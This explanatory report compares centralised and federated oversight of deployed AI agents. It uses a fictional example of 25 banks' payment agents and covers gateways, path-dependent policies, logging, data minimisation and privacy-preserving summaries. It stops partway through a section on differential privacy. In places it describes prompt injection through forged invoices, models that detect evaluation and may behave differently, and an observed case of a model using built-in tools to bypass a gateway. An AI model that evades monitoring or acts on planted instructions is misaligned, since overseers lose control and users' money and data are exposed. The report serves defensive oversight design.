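# Centralised and Federated Oversight of Deployed AI Agents: Visibility and Data Minimisation

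## What it means to oversee a deployed agent centrally or locally

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions, such as calling software tools, with limited human supervision. For example, an agent with access to a mailbox can send an email itself, whereas a chatbot only drafts it for a person to send. Organisations that run agents therefore need a way to stop actions that break the rules and to find out later what an agent did. An agent's oversight architecture is the arrangement that determines where the checks happen, where the records are kept and who can read them.

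Oversight of deployed agents can be centralised, federated or somewhere in between. In centralised oversight, a central authority, such as a company's control team, the provider of the AI model, an industry body or a state regulator, checks the agents' actions itself or holds the detailed records of them. In federated oversight, local nodes do this work. Each node belongs to one organisation or unit, applies shared rules to its agents, keeps the detailed records and sends only summaries to the central authority. Central records make it easier to notice patterns across organisations, but they also gather sensitive data in one place, where a single failure or break-in can affect everyone. Keeping records locally exposes less data, but patterns across organisations can go unnoticed, and the central authority must either trust the nodes or test them.

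### Agents and the parties around them

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares language models to copilots, which produce content on request, and agents to autopilots, which take actions on a user's behalf. Agents differ because they run in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through the available tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Software around the model, known as the harness, turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds the results back. The harness can also contain an enforcement point, which can allow an action, block it or hold it for a person's approval.

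A working agent involves several parties. The developer trains the underlying model or writes the software around it. The deployer is the organisation that runs the agent and answers for its use. The user gives the agent instructions, and a tool provider maintains an outside service that the agent calls, such as a booking site. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the same four roles but defines the deployer as the entity that operates an AI system and serves it to users. Under that definition, a company that offers a language model as an online service is a deployer even when a customer builds the agent on top of it. For oversight, it is more useful to identify who answers for the agent's conduct, which in this case is usually the customer.

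Whoever runs the system can in principle see all its inputs and outputs, while a tool provider sees only the requests that reach its own service.

This report uses a running example of twenty-five fictional banks and one fictional financial supervisor. Each bank runs a payment agent for its customers. When a shop owner tells the agent to pay this month's suppliers, the agent opens the invoices in the shop's mailbox, compares them with the order book and sends payment orders from the shop's account. The bank is the deployer and the shop owner is the user. The company that trained the model and the firm that wrote the surrounding software are developers, and the mail service and the payment network are tool providers. The supervisor is the central authority, and in a federated arrangement each bank's control system is a local node.

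No single party can make such an agent safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a companion report on agents that divides the practical duties among developers, deployers and cloud platforms. To keep an agent's permissions narrow, for instance, developers build checks that run before each tool call. Deployers fit the permissions to their own setting and decide which actions need fresh approval, and cloud platforms supply isolated environments. Once an agent runs somewhere that its developer does not control, part of the developer's job passes to the deployer.

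### Why release tests do not settle the matter

Developers now commonly test AI systems before release, mostly in controlled settings. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives several reasons why the results may not carry over to real use. The same input can produce different outputs. Real users and connected systems create situations that no tester arranged. Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently at other times. The publication draws on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers to identify the problems that practitioners see. This evidence is qualitative and does not measure how many failures monitoring catches. Rao, Keller and colleagues found wide agreement that monitoring after release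 is necessary, but very little settled practice on how to do it.

An agent can also change after it has been tested. Chan and colleagues point out that users and deployers fine-tune models, connect them to new tools and restructure the calls to them so that they pursue goals more effectively. Two instances of the same system may have different tools and instructions. A release test of the model behind all 25 payment agents would not cover one bank's later decision to connect its agent to a foreign-exchange service. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise says that an agent's behaviour in operation is hard to predict from earlier testing, and adds that people have fewer chances to step in before an agent's mistake takes effect.

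Kolt places this within the much older problem of delegating work to someone whose conduct one cannot fully observe. In his example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open which methods are acceptable, how often the agent should report back and when it needs the user's consent. Employers and shareholders deal with such gaps partly by monitoring. Kolt doubts that conventional monitoring will work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions and operate at unprecedented speed and scale. He concludes that agents need new technical and legal infrastructure. His doubts are a reason to be careful about how much to expect from any oversight architecture, central or local.

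### Enforcing, recording and reviewing

Oversight covers three separate tasks. Enforcing rules means deciding, before or during an action, whether to allow it. Recording means storing what the agent did. Reviewing means having a person or program read the records afterwards to find mistakes, breaches or patterns. A system can do any one of these without the others. For example, it can record a fraudulent payment without stopping it, or block the payment without recording the attempt.

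The EU's AI Act already separates the duty to log from the duty of human oversight. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) sets out the relevant articles, which apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires that such a system be technically able to log events automatically, and Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. Article 26 obliges the deployer to assign that oversight to competent people and to retain any logs under its control. A deployer could meet its logging duty and still breach its duty of human oversight.

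*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its engineering design for agents that work across organisations. Four layers can block a request, while a fifth only records every action that the design has checked.

Because the tasks are separable, each can sit in a different place. In the example of the banks, the choices look like this:

| Task | Placed centrally | Placed locally |
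|---|---|---|
| Enforcing rules | Every payment order passes through a gateway that the supervisor runs | Each bank's own software applies the shared rules |
| Recording actions | The supervisor stores the detailed records of all 25 banks | Each bank stores the detailed records of its own agent |
| Reviewing records | The supervisor's analysts search the records of all banks together | Each bank's compliance staff review their own records and report upward |

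Each of the three tasks can be done in two places, which gives eight possible arrangements, and several of the mixed ones are plausible. The banks might check payments in their own software, where a decision takes little time, and copy every detailed record to the supervisor. That counts as centralised oversight because the supervisor holds the detailed records, even though it never blocks a payment. Alternatively, the supervisor might run the gateway and store nothing. At the federated end, each bank enforces the rules, keeps its raw log (the detailed record of the agent's inputs, outputs and actions) and sends the supervisor a summary instead, which may consist of counts, alerts, selected fields or a written digest. Review is then split between the bank, which reads the raw log, and the supervisor, which reads the summary. "Centralised" and "federated" name the ends of this range, and a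 real system may sit at different points on it for different tasks. It may also move along the range if the supervisor gains the right to inspect some raw logs on request.

### Visibility

The framing of agent oversight as a question of visibility comes from a 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues, who define visibility as "information about where, why, how, and by whom AI agents are used". They discuss three measures for increasing it. Because the paper is a conceptual analysis and reports no experiment, it can support claims about what a measure might make possible, but not about how often the measure works or what it costs. Chan and colleagues call for more study of the measures instead of recommending immediate adoption.

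An agent identifier is a marker on an agent's output that shows other parties that an AI agent is involved, and possibly which one. It can be a watermark on an image or a header on a request to a tool. Somebody has to decide which outputs carry the marker, who can see it and whether it identifies a particular agent. It can also link to what the paper calls an agent card, with information about the underlying system, the tools the agent can reach and the people responsible for it. If payment orders carried such identifiers, the supervisor could trace a suspicious transfer to one bank's agent and ask that bank to investigate the agent or shut it down.

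Real-time monitoring means watching an agent's activity as it happens, usually with software, to flag or filter problems. Because decisions must be immediate, it works best for clear rules, such as spending caps, limits on tools or bans on disclosing certain data. It does not require keeping logs. Some cloud providers already offered business customers no-logging terms while still monitoring for abuse, although Google kept logs for 72 hours under its version. Some problems appear only when a monitor combines information from several agents. In price collusion, for example, each agent's prices may look normal on their own.

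Activity logs record selected inputs and outputs for later study. They matter most when harm takes time to become recognisable, so they may have to outlast the agent. They can range from a high-level summary to a record of everything the agent did. Deployers can keep logs that show how a tool affected the agent's overall behaviour, and tool providers can keep logs that show what agents did to the tool.

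Monitoring is used mostly for enforcement, and logs are used for recording and review. Identifiers make it possible to attribute what monitoring and logs reveal. *Visibility into AI Agents* concentrates on deployers because they already see an agent's inputs and outputs; agents that run outside any deployer are a separate and harder case. In a blog post of the same title that summarises the paper, Chan cautions that information reduces no risk until someone acts on it, and that large volumes of agent data will make acting on it slower. This caution applies to every oversight architecture.

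### Data minimisation

Overseers who want more visibility have reason to collect more data, but data protection law limits the personal data they may collect. Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), sets out the principle of data minimisation, which requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. According to the European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR*, an organisation must tell people the specific purpose for which it collects their data, and may collect and process only the data needed for that purpose.

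The test depends on the purpose, so it limits logging without forbidding it. A bank that wants to enforce a cap on the size of payments needs to record the amount, the account and the time, and perhaps the name of whoever approved an exception, but not the text of the emails that the agent read. If the purpose is to investigate whether a forged invoice misled the agent, the text of that invoice may well be necessary. The data must also be "adequate", so a record with too little information for its purpose also falls short of the principle. Neighbouring provisions bar an organisation from using data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for, and from keeping it in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. Article 5(2), by contrast, gives organisations a reason to keep records, because it requires the organisation in charge of the processing to be able to demonstrate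 that it complies, which is difficult with no records at all.

Data minimisation matters more for agents than for ordinary software, because an agent's log is often a record of its user's life or work. Chan and colleagues observe that if agents take over a wide range of human activities, information about the agents may amount to information about their users. The shop owner's payment agent reads a mailbox, so its raw log could contain supplier prices, a dispute with the landlord and a letter from a clinic, none of which the shop owner meant to show to the bank, let alone to a supervisor. Some of this is commercially sensitive but not personal data, so data minimisation does not protect it. Business customers press separately for that information to be kept confidential.

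One way to keep less data is to store only an action's metadata, such as its time, the parties, the tool used and the outcome, and leave out its content. Chan notes that it may sometimes be enough to know that an agent used a certain tool, without the precise inputs and outputs. The log in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* follows this approach, storing a short cryptographic fingerprint of the tool's arguments instead of the arguments themselves. An entry shows that the payment tool ran at a given time, but a reader can't work out from the entry alone who received the money.

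Storing data locally does not by itself satisfy the principle of data minimisation. A bank that keeps every email its agent has opened may hold far more than it needs, even if it shares none of them. Federated oversight reduces the number of parties that receive the detailed data, but minimisation also limits what the original holder may collect.

### Two other uses of "federated"

Federated oversight borrows the idea of leaving data with its owners from federated learning, but has a different purpose. In federated learning, several owners train one model together. Each trains on its own data and shares the resulting changes to the model instead of the data. Federated oversight produces an account of what agents did, so the 25 banks could practise it without training a model together.

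Reid and colleagues use "federated governance" in yet another sense, as one of three tiers. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent in a system. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under an agreed set of rules. In open environments, agents interact with no central governing authority, and any common standards are voluntary.

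The tiers classify deployments by who sets the rules between agents, not by where the records go. An online marketplace where rival sellers' pricing agents compete under the platform's terms has federated governance, even if the platform logs every move centrally. A company that governs all its agents from head office can still leave the detailed logs with its divisions and collect summaries. The 25 banks, whose agents share a payment network and a supervisor's rules, would fall in the federated tier whether their oversight was centralised or federated.

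Reid and colleagues also say that, unless organisations arrange otherwise, each keeps its own logs and monitoring, and these are not combined. This is local record-keeping, which falls well short of federated oversight. For federated oversight, the banks would have to agree on what to check and what to record, and the supervisor would need summaries that mean the same thing from every bank.

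## How one agent action is checked and recorded in each architecture

Suppose the shop owner's payment agent opens an invoice for €3,400 from a packaging supplier the shop has never paid. The agent finds the matching entry in the order book and prepares a payment order. One of the shared rules in the banking example requires a person's approval for any payment above €2,000 to a new payee. Under either architecture, software has to recognise that the rule applies, hold the payment until someone approves it and record what happened.

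### The payment through a central gateway

Under centralised oversight, the agent cannot reach the payment network directly. Its harness sends the proposed payment to the supervisor's gateway, a server that all such requests must pass through. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that run on cloud infrastructure, places such a gateway between agents and all their tools. For each request, the gateway produces a structured description of the agent, user, tool, arguments (here the payee, amount and reference text) and session. A separate program, the policy engine, checks this description against the rules.

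The gateway also has to establish whose authority the agent is acting on. An agent reads invoices and emails that anyone could have written, so a line in an invoice claiming that the owner has approved the payment must not count as approval. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway in which the user cryptographically signs every message and the gateway ties each tool call to the latest message it has verified. Text from an invoice therefore cannot change whose permissions apply. It can still mislead the agent into proposing a payment that the shop owner is entitled to make, so the rules also limit amounts and payees.

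The policy engine needs the shop's payment history to apply the new-payee rule, and the supervisor already has this history if every earlier payment went through the gateway. The engine finds no earlier payment to the supplier, so the gateway holds the order. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes showing the approver the clause that triggered the hold next to the payment, so that the approver judges the action against a rule instead of reading raw data. Once the shop owner approves, the gateway forwards the order to the payment network and stores the full record. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the gateway refuses any action it cannot record.

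Gateways already exist as products. *GatewayBench* (2026) evaluates seven of them, including LiteLLM and AgentCore from Amazon Web Services. A supervisor's gateway for 25 banks would apply the same design across separate organisations.

### The payment through a local node

Under federated oversight, the supervisor writes the rules, signs them digitally and sends them to the banks before there is any payment to check. Each bank's node verifies the signature before loading the rules. In *Mandato*, for example, a signed rule set lists each tool's argument limits, an optional quota such as a total payment amount, and whether a call may run automatically, needs confirmation or is forbidden.

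Racioppi's design also lets the holder of a permission pass it on only in a narrower form. This rule is meant for agents that delegate to other agents, but it would also suit the banks, since a bank could lower the €2,000 threshold for its own customers but not raise it. Racioppi's company, Hyperlabs, is still building the design, which covers only a single authority. It does not specify what happens when two organisations set conflicting quotas for the same agent.

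When the shop's agent proposes the payment, the bank's node looks up the supplier in the bank's own records, finds nothing and holds the order. The shop owner approves it, the node sends it to the payment network, and the raw log stays at the bank. At the end of the day, the node sends the supervisor a summary report, which might count the payments it allowed, held and blocked. From those counts, the supervisor learns that the bank held one more order but learns nothing about the shop. How much a summary reveals depends on how the node condenses the records.

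| Step | Who sees the data under centralised oversight | Who sees the data under federated oversight |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the invoice and the order book | The bank, and the supervisor if reading also goes through the gateway | The bank |
| The agent proposes the payment | The bank and the supervisor see the payee, amount and reference text | The bank |
| The policy engine applies the rule | The supervisor uses the shop's payment history | The bank uses the shop's payment history |
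| The shop owner approves | The bank and the supervisor | The bank |
| The payment goes out | The payment network sees the order | The payment network sees the order |
| The software stores the record | The supervisor holds the full record | The bank holds the raw log, and the supervisor receives a summary |

The first row depends on which calls the gateway handles. A gateway that handles only payment orders collects much less about the shop, but it cannot apply rules that depend on what the agent has read. Even a gateway that handles every tool call misses the model's reasoning, its reads from memory and actions inside an isolated environment for running code, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). A local node in the same position misses the same things.

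### Deciding on a rule and enforcing it

Deciding means evaluating a request against a rule. Enforcing means carrying out the decision by releasing, holding or dropping the order. Engineers often give these jobs to separate components, called a policy decision point and a policy enforcement point. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026), one component decides with the whole session in view. Existing controls in the network, the identity system, the agent's machine and the data store then carry out the decision. Besides permission and refusal, the possible outcomes include changing a request's arguments and rolling back an action.

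Because deciding and enforcing are separable jobs, the supervisor could run only the decision point and leave enforcement to each bank's software. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) describes a precedent from computer networking called SANE, in which a central server makes all access decisions and simple switches enforce them. Where the decision is made matters more for data minimisation than where it is enforced, because whoever decides needs every fact the rule depends on, such as the shop's past payees, while the enforcing software needs only the order and the verdict.

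Enforcement fails if the agent can bypass the component that enforces the rule. Suppose the payment network accepts any order that carries the bank's key. If the agent's own software has a copy of the key, it can submit an order without a check. The enforcing component must therefore be the only holder of the credentials for the action. Kodathala observed a bypass in tests with two agent runtimes, the programs that run an agent. When their built-in tools for files, commands and web access stayed switched on beside the gateway, the model used those tools to perform the sensitive action without going through the gateway.

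Kodathala proposes disabling the overlapping tools and keeping the secrets in a broker, which grants access only after the gateway has authorised a call. Racioppi addresses the same gap at the tool servers, which accept connections only from the gateway. In the banking example, a central gateway would have to hold keys that can move money at all 25 banks, so a break-in there would be far more serious than a break-in at one node. Under federated oversight, each node holds only its own bank's key, but the supervisor then has to find out whether a bank has left a second copy elsewhere, for instance in a maintenance script. Payments made with that copy would bypass the node and be missing from its summary report.

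Kodathala tested this kind of control by running the gateway on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that uses hidden instructions to try to hijack agents doing simulated work. The gateway blocked all seven tool calls that served the attacker, but also blocked one legitimate payment to a first-time payee. Spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text for the model, let two attacks succeed. Seven calls are too few to estimate a success rate, and Kodathala works at SportsVision AI, the company that released the gateway.

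### Rules that depend on earlier steps

The new-payee rule needs only the proposed payment and some stored facts. Other rules depend on what the agent did earlier in the task. Suppose the payment agent may also open the bank's customer files, which contain identity documents and account histories. A payment order has a free-text reference field, so an agent misled by a forged invoice could copy another customer's details into it and send them out with the money. A list of permissions would allow both steps, since the agent may open files and send payments. Tallam points out that existing policy engines typically evaluate each request independently, and so cannot connect the two steps.

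Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, address this with policies on paths. A path is the sequence of steps that an agent has taken on a task, each with its type, input and output. A policy is then a function

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent's identity, P the path so far, s\* the action that the agent proposes and Σ the state that the organisation keeps across all its agents, such as which agent has read which kind of data. The result is the probability that carrying out s\* would violate the policy. A rule against external transfers after reading customer files could look like this:

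```
function no_transfer_after_customer_files(agent, path, action, org_state):
    if action.type != "external_transfer":
        return 0
    for step in path:
        if step.type == "read" and step.data_label == "customer_file":
            return 1
    return 0
```

The payment scores 0 if the agent has read only the invoice and the order book, and 1 if it has also opened a customer file. This rule uses only the agent's path and the proposed action. A variant could also use the agent's identity, to exempt an agent whose task requires both steps, or the organisational state, to catch cases where one agent reads the file and another sends the payment.

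Scores can also fall between 0 and 1. One of the paper's examples divides the highest sensitivity level that the agent has touched by the top of the scale, so an external message after reading level-3 data on a four-level scale would score 0.75. The policy engine combines all the rules into a single score for the step:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

The combined score is the probability that the action violates at least one rule, if the violations are independent. Ten rules that each return 0.1 give a combined score of about 0.65. The paper acknowledges that a large set of rules could therefore block actions that no single rule would block. The organisation sets the thresholds at which the engine allows an action, pauses it for a person's approval or blocks it.

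Kaptein and colleagues require the function to be deterministic, so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce any decision. They also note that most rules do not need the whole path. For the rule above, the node can keep a yes-or-no flag for whether the agent has opened a customer file, without storing the file's contents. The node can therefore apply a path-dependent rule while keeping little data, although an auditor will need more data to check whether the flag was right.

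The framework covers only agents within a single organisation and leaves the sharing of Σ between organisations as an open problem. A bank's node therefore cannot apply a rule about what agents at other banks have just done, although a central gateway could. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Two of its three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, which is developing a policy engine of this kind. Kyvvu's engine treats the scores as signs of severity because nobody has yet calibrated them against real violations.

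### A test with data protection rules

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on path-dependent rules. Its monitor, C-Trace, turns four GDPR principles into checks on an agent's path. Consent must come before any processing that relies on it. Every purpose must appear on a declared list. A tool call may carry only the kinds of data that its purpose requires. After a person asks for erasure, no later step may disclose their data. C-Trace intercepts each tool call and model output, labels the kinds of data and the purposes involved, and then forwards, redacts or blocks the call or output.

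The researchers tested the monitor on four agents: a shopping assistant, an airline agent, a medical agent and a bank agent that signs up new customers. All four used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and did not refuse requests, so the results would reflect the monitor rather than the model's caution. Each agent went through 400 dialogues designed to provoke a violation and 100 harmless ones. A separate program judged whether a violation had got past the monitor.

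Without a monitor, the bank agent processed data without consent in all 100 dialogues designed to make it do so. The figure was still 100 with Presidio, a Microsoft tool that recognises personal data in individual messages, because it keeps no history and so cannot tell whether the customer has consented. Presidio did stop the bank agent from collecting unnecessary data. C-Trace blocked every violation by all four agents and raised no false alarms on the harmless dialogues.

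That perfect score depended on complete and accurate data labels. When the researchers hid each label from the monitor with a probability of 10%, it missed up to 12% of violations, depending on the agent and the type of attack. At 50%, the highest miss rate was 60%, for the bank agent disclosing data after an erasure request. Adding false labels at a 10% rate caused false alarms in up to 16% of harmless dialogues. Kahani and colleagues therefore treat the result with perfect labels as a check of the rules' logic, not as a guarantee for real use. The attack prompts were also fixed in advance, so they could not adapt when the monitor blocked them, and none of the agents served real customers.

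The researchers also wrote the same policy in a second language that auditors can run on stored records, and the two versions agreed on all 720 test traces. Under federated oversight, a supervisor could recheck a bank's decisions this way if the bank handed over the records. When a language model judged a sample of the violations from the text of the GDPR alone, it agreed with the test's verdict in 99% of data minimisation cases but only 71% of consent cases. If 25 banks each turned a consent rule into software on their own, their counts of violations might therefore not be comparable.

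### The hybrid arrangement

In a common hybrid, the central authority writes the rules, local software decides, and only selected information goes to the centre. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a related pattern in which a small program called a sidecar runs beside each agent and intercepts its outgoing calls. The sidecar limits what the agent may do and strips out personal data, then forwards the calls to a central gateway, which applies rules that span several agents, such as a shared budget. This keeps local checks fast and still lets the centre follow work across agents. According to the guide, a single gateway is easier to run and audit, but it adds a single point of failure and may slow down a large fleet of agents. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) also propose an architecture whose control functions can run centrally, by region or in local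 domains that share policies, but they report no measurements.

A sidecar that forwards every call still gives the centre a lot of data. The banks could disclose less. For example, each node could send the supervisor full records of blocked payments and payments above €50,000, and only counts for the rest. The shop's €3,400 order would then appear only as one of the total number of held orders.

Another option is to split each record. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping metadata widely available for audits and the content under stricter controls for incident investigations. A metadata record can be small. In *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds the gateway into an operating system, an entry consists of the time, the agent, the tool, a fingerprint of the arguments, the check that settled the decision, the verdict and a link to the previous entry. A bank could send such entries to the supervisor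 without sharing the invoices and account numbers.

### An experiment on where checks sit

Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee of the software company Red Hat compared central, distributed and hybrid control in one experiment, which they believe is the first of its kind. They presented the paper, *Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?*, at the 2025 International Conference on AI Research. Three agents worked in sequence on 50 questions from SQuAD, a public dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles. The first classified each question, the second retrieved information and drafted an answer, and the third shortened the answer.

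The centralised version checked the final answer once. In the distributed version, each agent checked its own output and tried again if the output failed. The hybrid version skipped extra checks when its confidence in the retrieved information was high. A language model scored the results on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Centralised | Distributed | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 22.0 seconds | 102.4 seconds | 20.9 seconds |
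| Task completion | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Answer relevance | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Transparency | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

The distributed version took more than four times as long, mainly because it ran more checks and repeated failed steps. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of where checks take place from that of how many there are. "Transparency" here means how clearly the agents explained their reasoning, not who can read the records.

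The distributed version also represents federated oversight poorly, because each agent checked itself, whereas a bank's node is separate from the agent and holds the credentials the agent needs. Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee conclude that distributed control improves safety, but none of their measures tests safety, because the agents only answered questions, took no consequential actions and faced no attacks. The experiment does suggest that repeated checks by a language model are slow, wherever they run.

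### Records that exist already

Several parties record parts of an agent's work whether or not anyone has designed an oversight architecture. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) maps these records for different kinds of deployment, drawing on published literature and practitioner interviews. If the bank runs the agent in its own cloud but uses a model hosted by another company, the model provider receives a request at each reasoning step. The request contains whatever the model has to read, so the provider receives the text of the invoice before the agent has proposed a payment. Federated oversight between the bank and the supervisor would not change what the provider receives.

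The bank's own systems can hold the most detailed trace, because a deployer can use tracing software such as OpenTelemetry to record the agent's reasoning steps, inputs, outputs and exact tool calls. The mail service can log which messages the agent opened, and the payment network has the order, but neither record shows why the agent paid the supplier. Joining these records requires a shared identifier, such as the trace ID that the gateway in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* attaches to every call.

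If the bank instead buys a finished agent from a software vendor, the vendor holds the detailed records and gives each client a filtered view of that client's activity (Bollinger et al.). Only the vendor can see patterns across clients, and it has no obligation to disclose them. A vendor that served ten of the 25 banks would know more about those banks' agents collectively than any of the banks or, under federated oversight, the supervisor. If an agent runs entirely on its operator's hardware with a downloaded model, outsiders can inspect almost nothing except its dealings with outside services.

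### Monitoring in 2026 and its cost

These accounts establish what organisations can record, which may be much more than they do record. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) argues that mature infrastructure for monitoring agents at the current scale does not yet exist, and that engineering budgets rather than risk determine what companies monitor. It also reports that the share of "action" tools, which edit files, run code or carry out transactions, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Large technology companies also have trouble. Google DeepMind published a plan in June 2026 for monitoring its internal agents and expects containment to become increasingly costly. At Meta, an internal agent exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March before anyone caught it.

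Evaluating fixed rules takes little time compared with calling a model or tool. C-Trace needed a median of 1.8 microseconds per event, *Governed MCP* needs 0.73 microseconds to write an audit entry, and Kodathala's gateway takes at most 0.03 milliseconds to decide, while a single model or tool call takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds. However, the developers measured their own prototypes, and the figures cover only the decision or the log entry. They exclude the time taken to reach a shared gateway over a network, which is the part of the delay that depends on whether the check is central or local. Racioppi plans to measure the whole delay but has not published results.

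Full logging costs more. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and check their credit histories. They argue that storing and processing a record of every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents would be impractical, although they give no price. Paying for full logging would still not give the bank all the data, because the data is spread across companies that do not share it.

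AI systems that look for problems in real time add a further cost. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers, which detect policy violations in a model's outputs, at first raised the cost of running the model by 23%. Anthropic later cut this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and the expensive analysis only on the small share that looked risky. A bank that spends €100,000 a month on running models would pay an extra €23,000 a month at the first rate and about €1,000 at the second. These are Anthropic's own figures for its own system, and catching a misdirected payment may be harder or easier than catching a forbidden output.

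People still have to review what the software flags. In cybersecurity, analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and Srikumar and Nguyen cite a burnout rate of 71% among staff in security operations centres. They recommend that companies monitor high-stakes agents closely and others lightly, and that the industry agree on a common format for agent records. In the banking example, the shared rules would also have to define which agents count as high-stakes. Otherwise, one bank might report on its payment agent in detail while another sent only a daily total, and the supervisor could not tell whether differences between the reports came from the agents or from the monitoring.

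## What a summary report reveals and conceals

The bank's node can condense its record of the shop's €3,400 payment by selecting some of the fields, counting payments, adding random noise to the counts or having a language model write a digest. Suppose the raw log contains the names of the shop and the supplier, the supplier's email address, the amount, the time, the owner's approval, the text of the invoice and a payment reference that reads "Gift boxes for the Lindner wedding". Each method discards a different part of this record, and a reader can sometimes recover information it was supposed to remove.

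### Selecting fields

The simplest way to shorten a record is to leave out the fields that identify someone, but rules often depend on those fields. The supervisor cannot tell whether the bank applied the new-payee rule correctly without knowing something about the payee.

Oswal (2026), in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*, addresses this by sorting every field of an action into one of three tiers. A field leaves in its raw form if rules may need it and it identifies nobody. If rules need a field that does identify a person or record, it leaves only as a projection, a less specific value that software computes from the original. A field that no rule needs never leaves. In Oswal's own system, the selected data goes to a policy engine and a permanent log, but a bank's node could apply the same tiers to its summary report:

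| Field in the raw log | Tier | What the supervisor receives |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Sent raw | €3,400 |
| Payee | Sent as a projection | "Known payee: no" |
| Supplier's email address | Sent as a projection | The part after the @ sign |
| Payment reference | Never leaves | Nothing |

The supervisor can work out from the first two rows that the bank had to hold the order, without learning whom the shop paid. Of Oswal's five projections, the yes-or-no answer about the payee reveals the least because it gives only the fact that the rule depends on. A supplier's email domain reveals almost nothing if it belongs to a large public provider, but a small firm's own domain may identify the firm, and a series of domains reveals whom the shop trades with. Another projection keeps only the host name of an outside service that the agent called. If that service is a specialist medical one, its name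 still discloses what kind of matter was involved, and Oswal offers no remedy for this.

Oswal classified 19 fields across five types of action. Eleven leave raw, six leave as projections, and two, the subject line of an email and the memo on a payment, never leave. The classification follows the company's own reference rules, and the system runs only in a few private pilots, so the figures do not show how much another organisation could withhold.

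Projections can also fail. An early version of the file-path projection was supposed to replace identifiers with a placeholder, but it left "patient-record-778812" untouched because it recognised only path segments that consisted entirely of an identifier. An automated test caught the error. The corrected version drops the last part of every path, so nobody can write rules about file names any more. Oswal concludes that dropping a whole component is safer than trying to clean it.

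Unclassified fields stay local by default, so the greater risk is a later change to the table of tiers. If an administrator moves the payment reference into the raw tier, every later report will contain it, and no blocked payment or error message will reveal the change. Oswal therefore lets the organisation that runs the agent set a limit on disclosure that the central table cannot exceed, although this limit is off by default. In the banking example, the limit would prevent the supervisor from exposing the payment references of all 25 banks with a single edit.

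### Counting

A count removes individual records. If the bank reports that it held 41 orders today, the shop's order appears only as one of the 41. Small counts give less protection, because a report of one held order from a florist in a particular town may identify the florist. Many systems therefore suppress any group below a minimum size.

A reader can sometimes recover a suppressed number by subtraction. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of a group of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The one remaining conversation must show high frustration, even if the report leaves that category out. This also works on overlapping totals. If the supervisor receives the number of held orders for all shops and for all shops except florists, it can calculate the number for florists.

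Secure aggregation also hides each bank's count, so the supervisor learns only the total. In one common form, each pair of banks agrees on a secret random number, which one bank adds to its count and the other subtracts. Suppose banks A, B and C hold 41, 12 and 30 orders. A and B agree on 500, A and C on 200, and B and C on 900.

| Bank | True count | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | + 500 + 200 | 741 |
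| B | 12 | − 500 + 900 | 412 |
| C | 30 | − 200 − 900 | −1,070 |
| Total | 83 | 0 | 83 |

The masks cancel in the sum. Real systems draw them from a very large range, so nobody can infer a bank's count from its masked number alone. But if A and B both disclosed their counts to the supervisor, it could subtract them from the total and obtain C's. The protocol also needs a way to recover if a bank goes offline after agreeing on its masks, because the remaining masks would no longer cancel.

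Secure aggregation works well for questions about the whole sector, such as whether held orders are rising, but poorly for supervising individual banks. If the total jumps from 83 to 183, the supervisor cannot tell whether one bank has a serious problem or all three have a small one. The supervisor also cannot tell if a bank has sent a false count.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can change what a reader sees. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the standard definition. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and for any set of outputs E,

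Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The term δ allows for a small probability that the rest of the bound fails, and it is zero in the following example.

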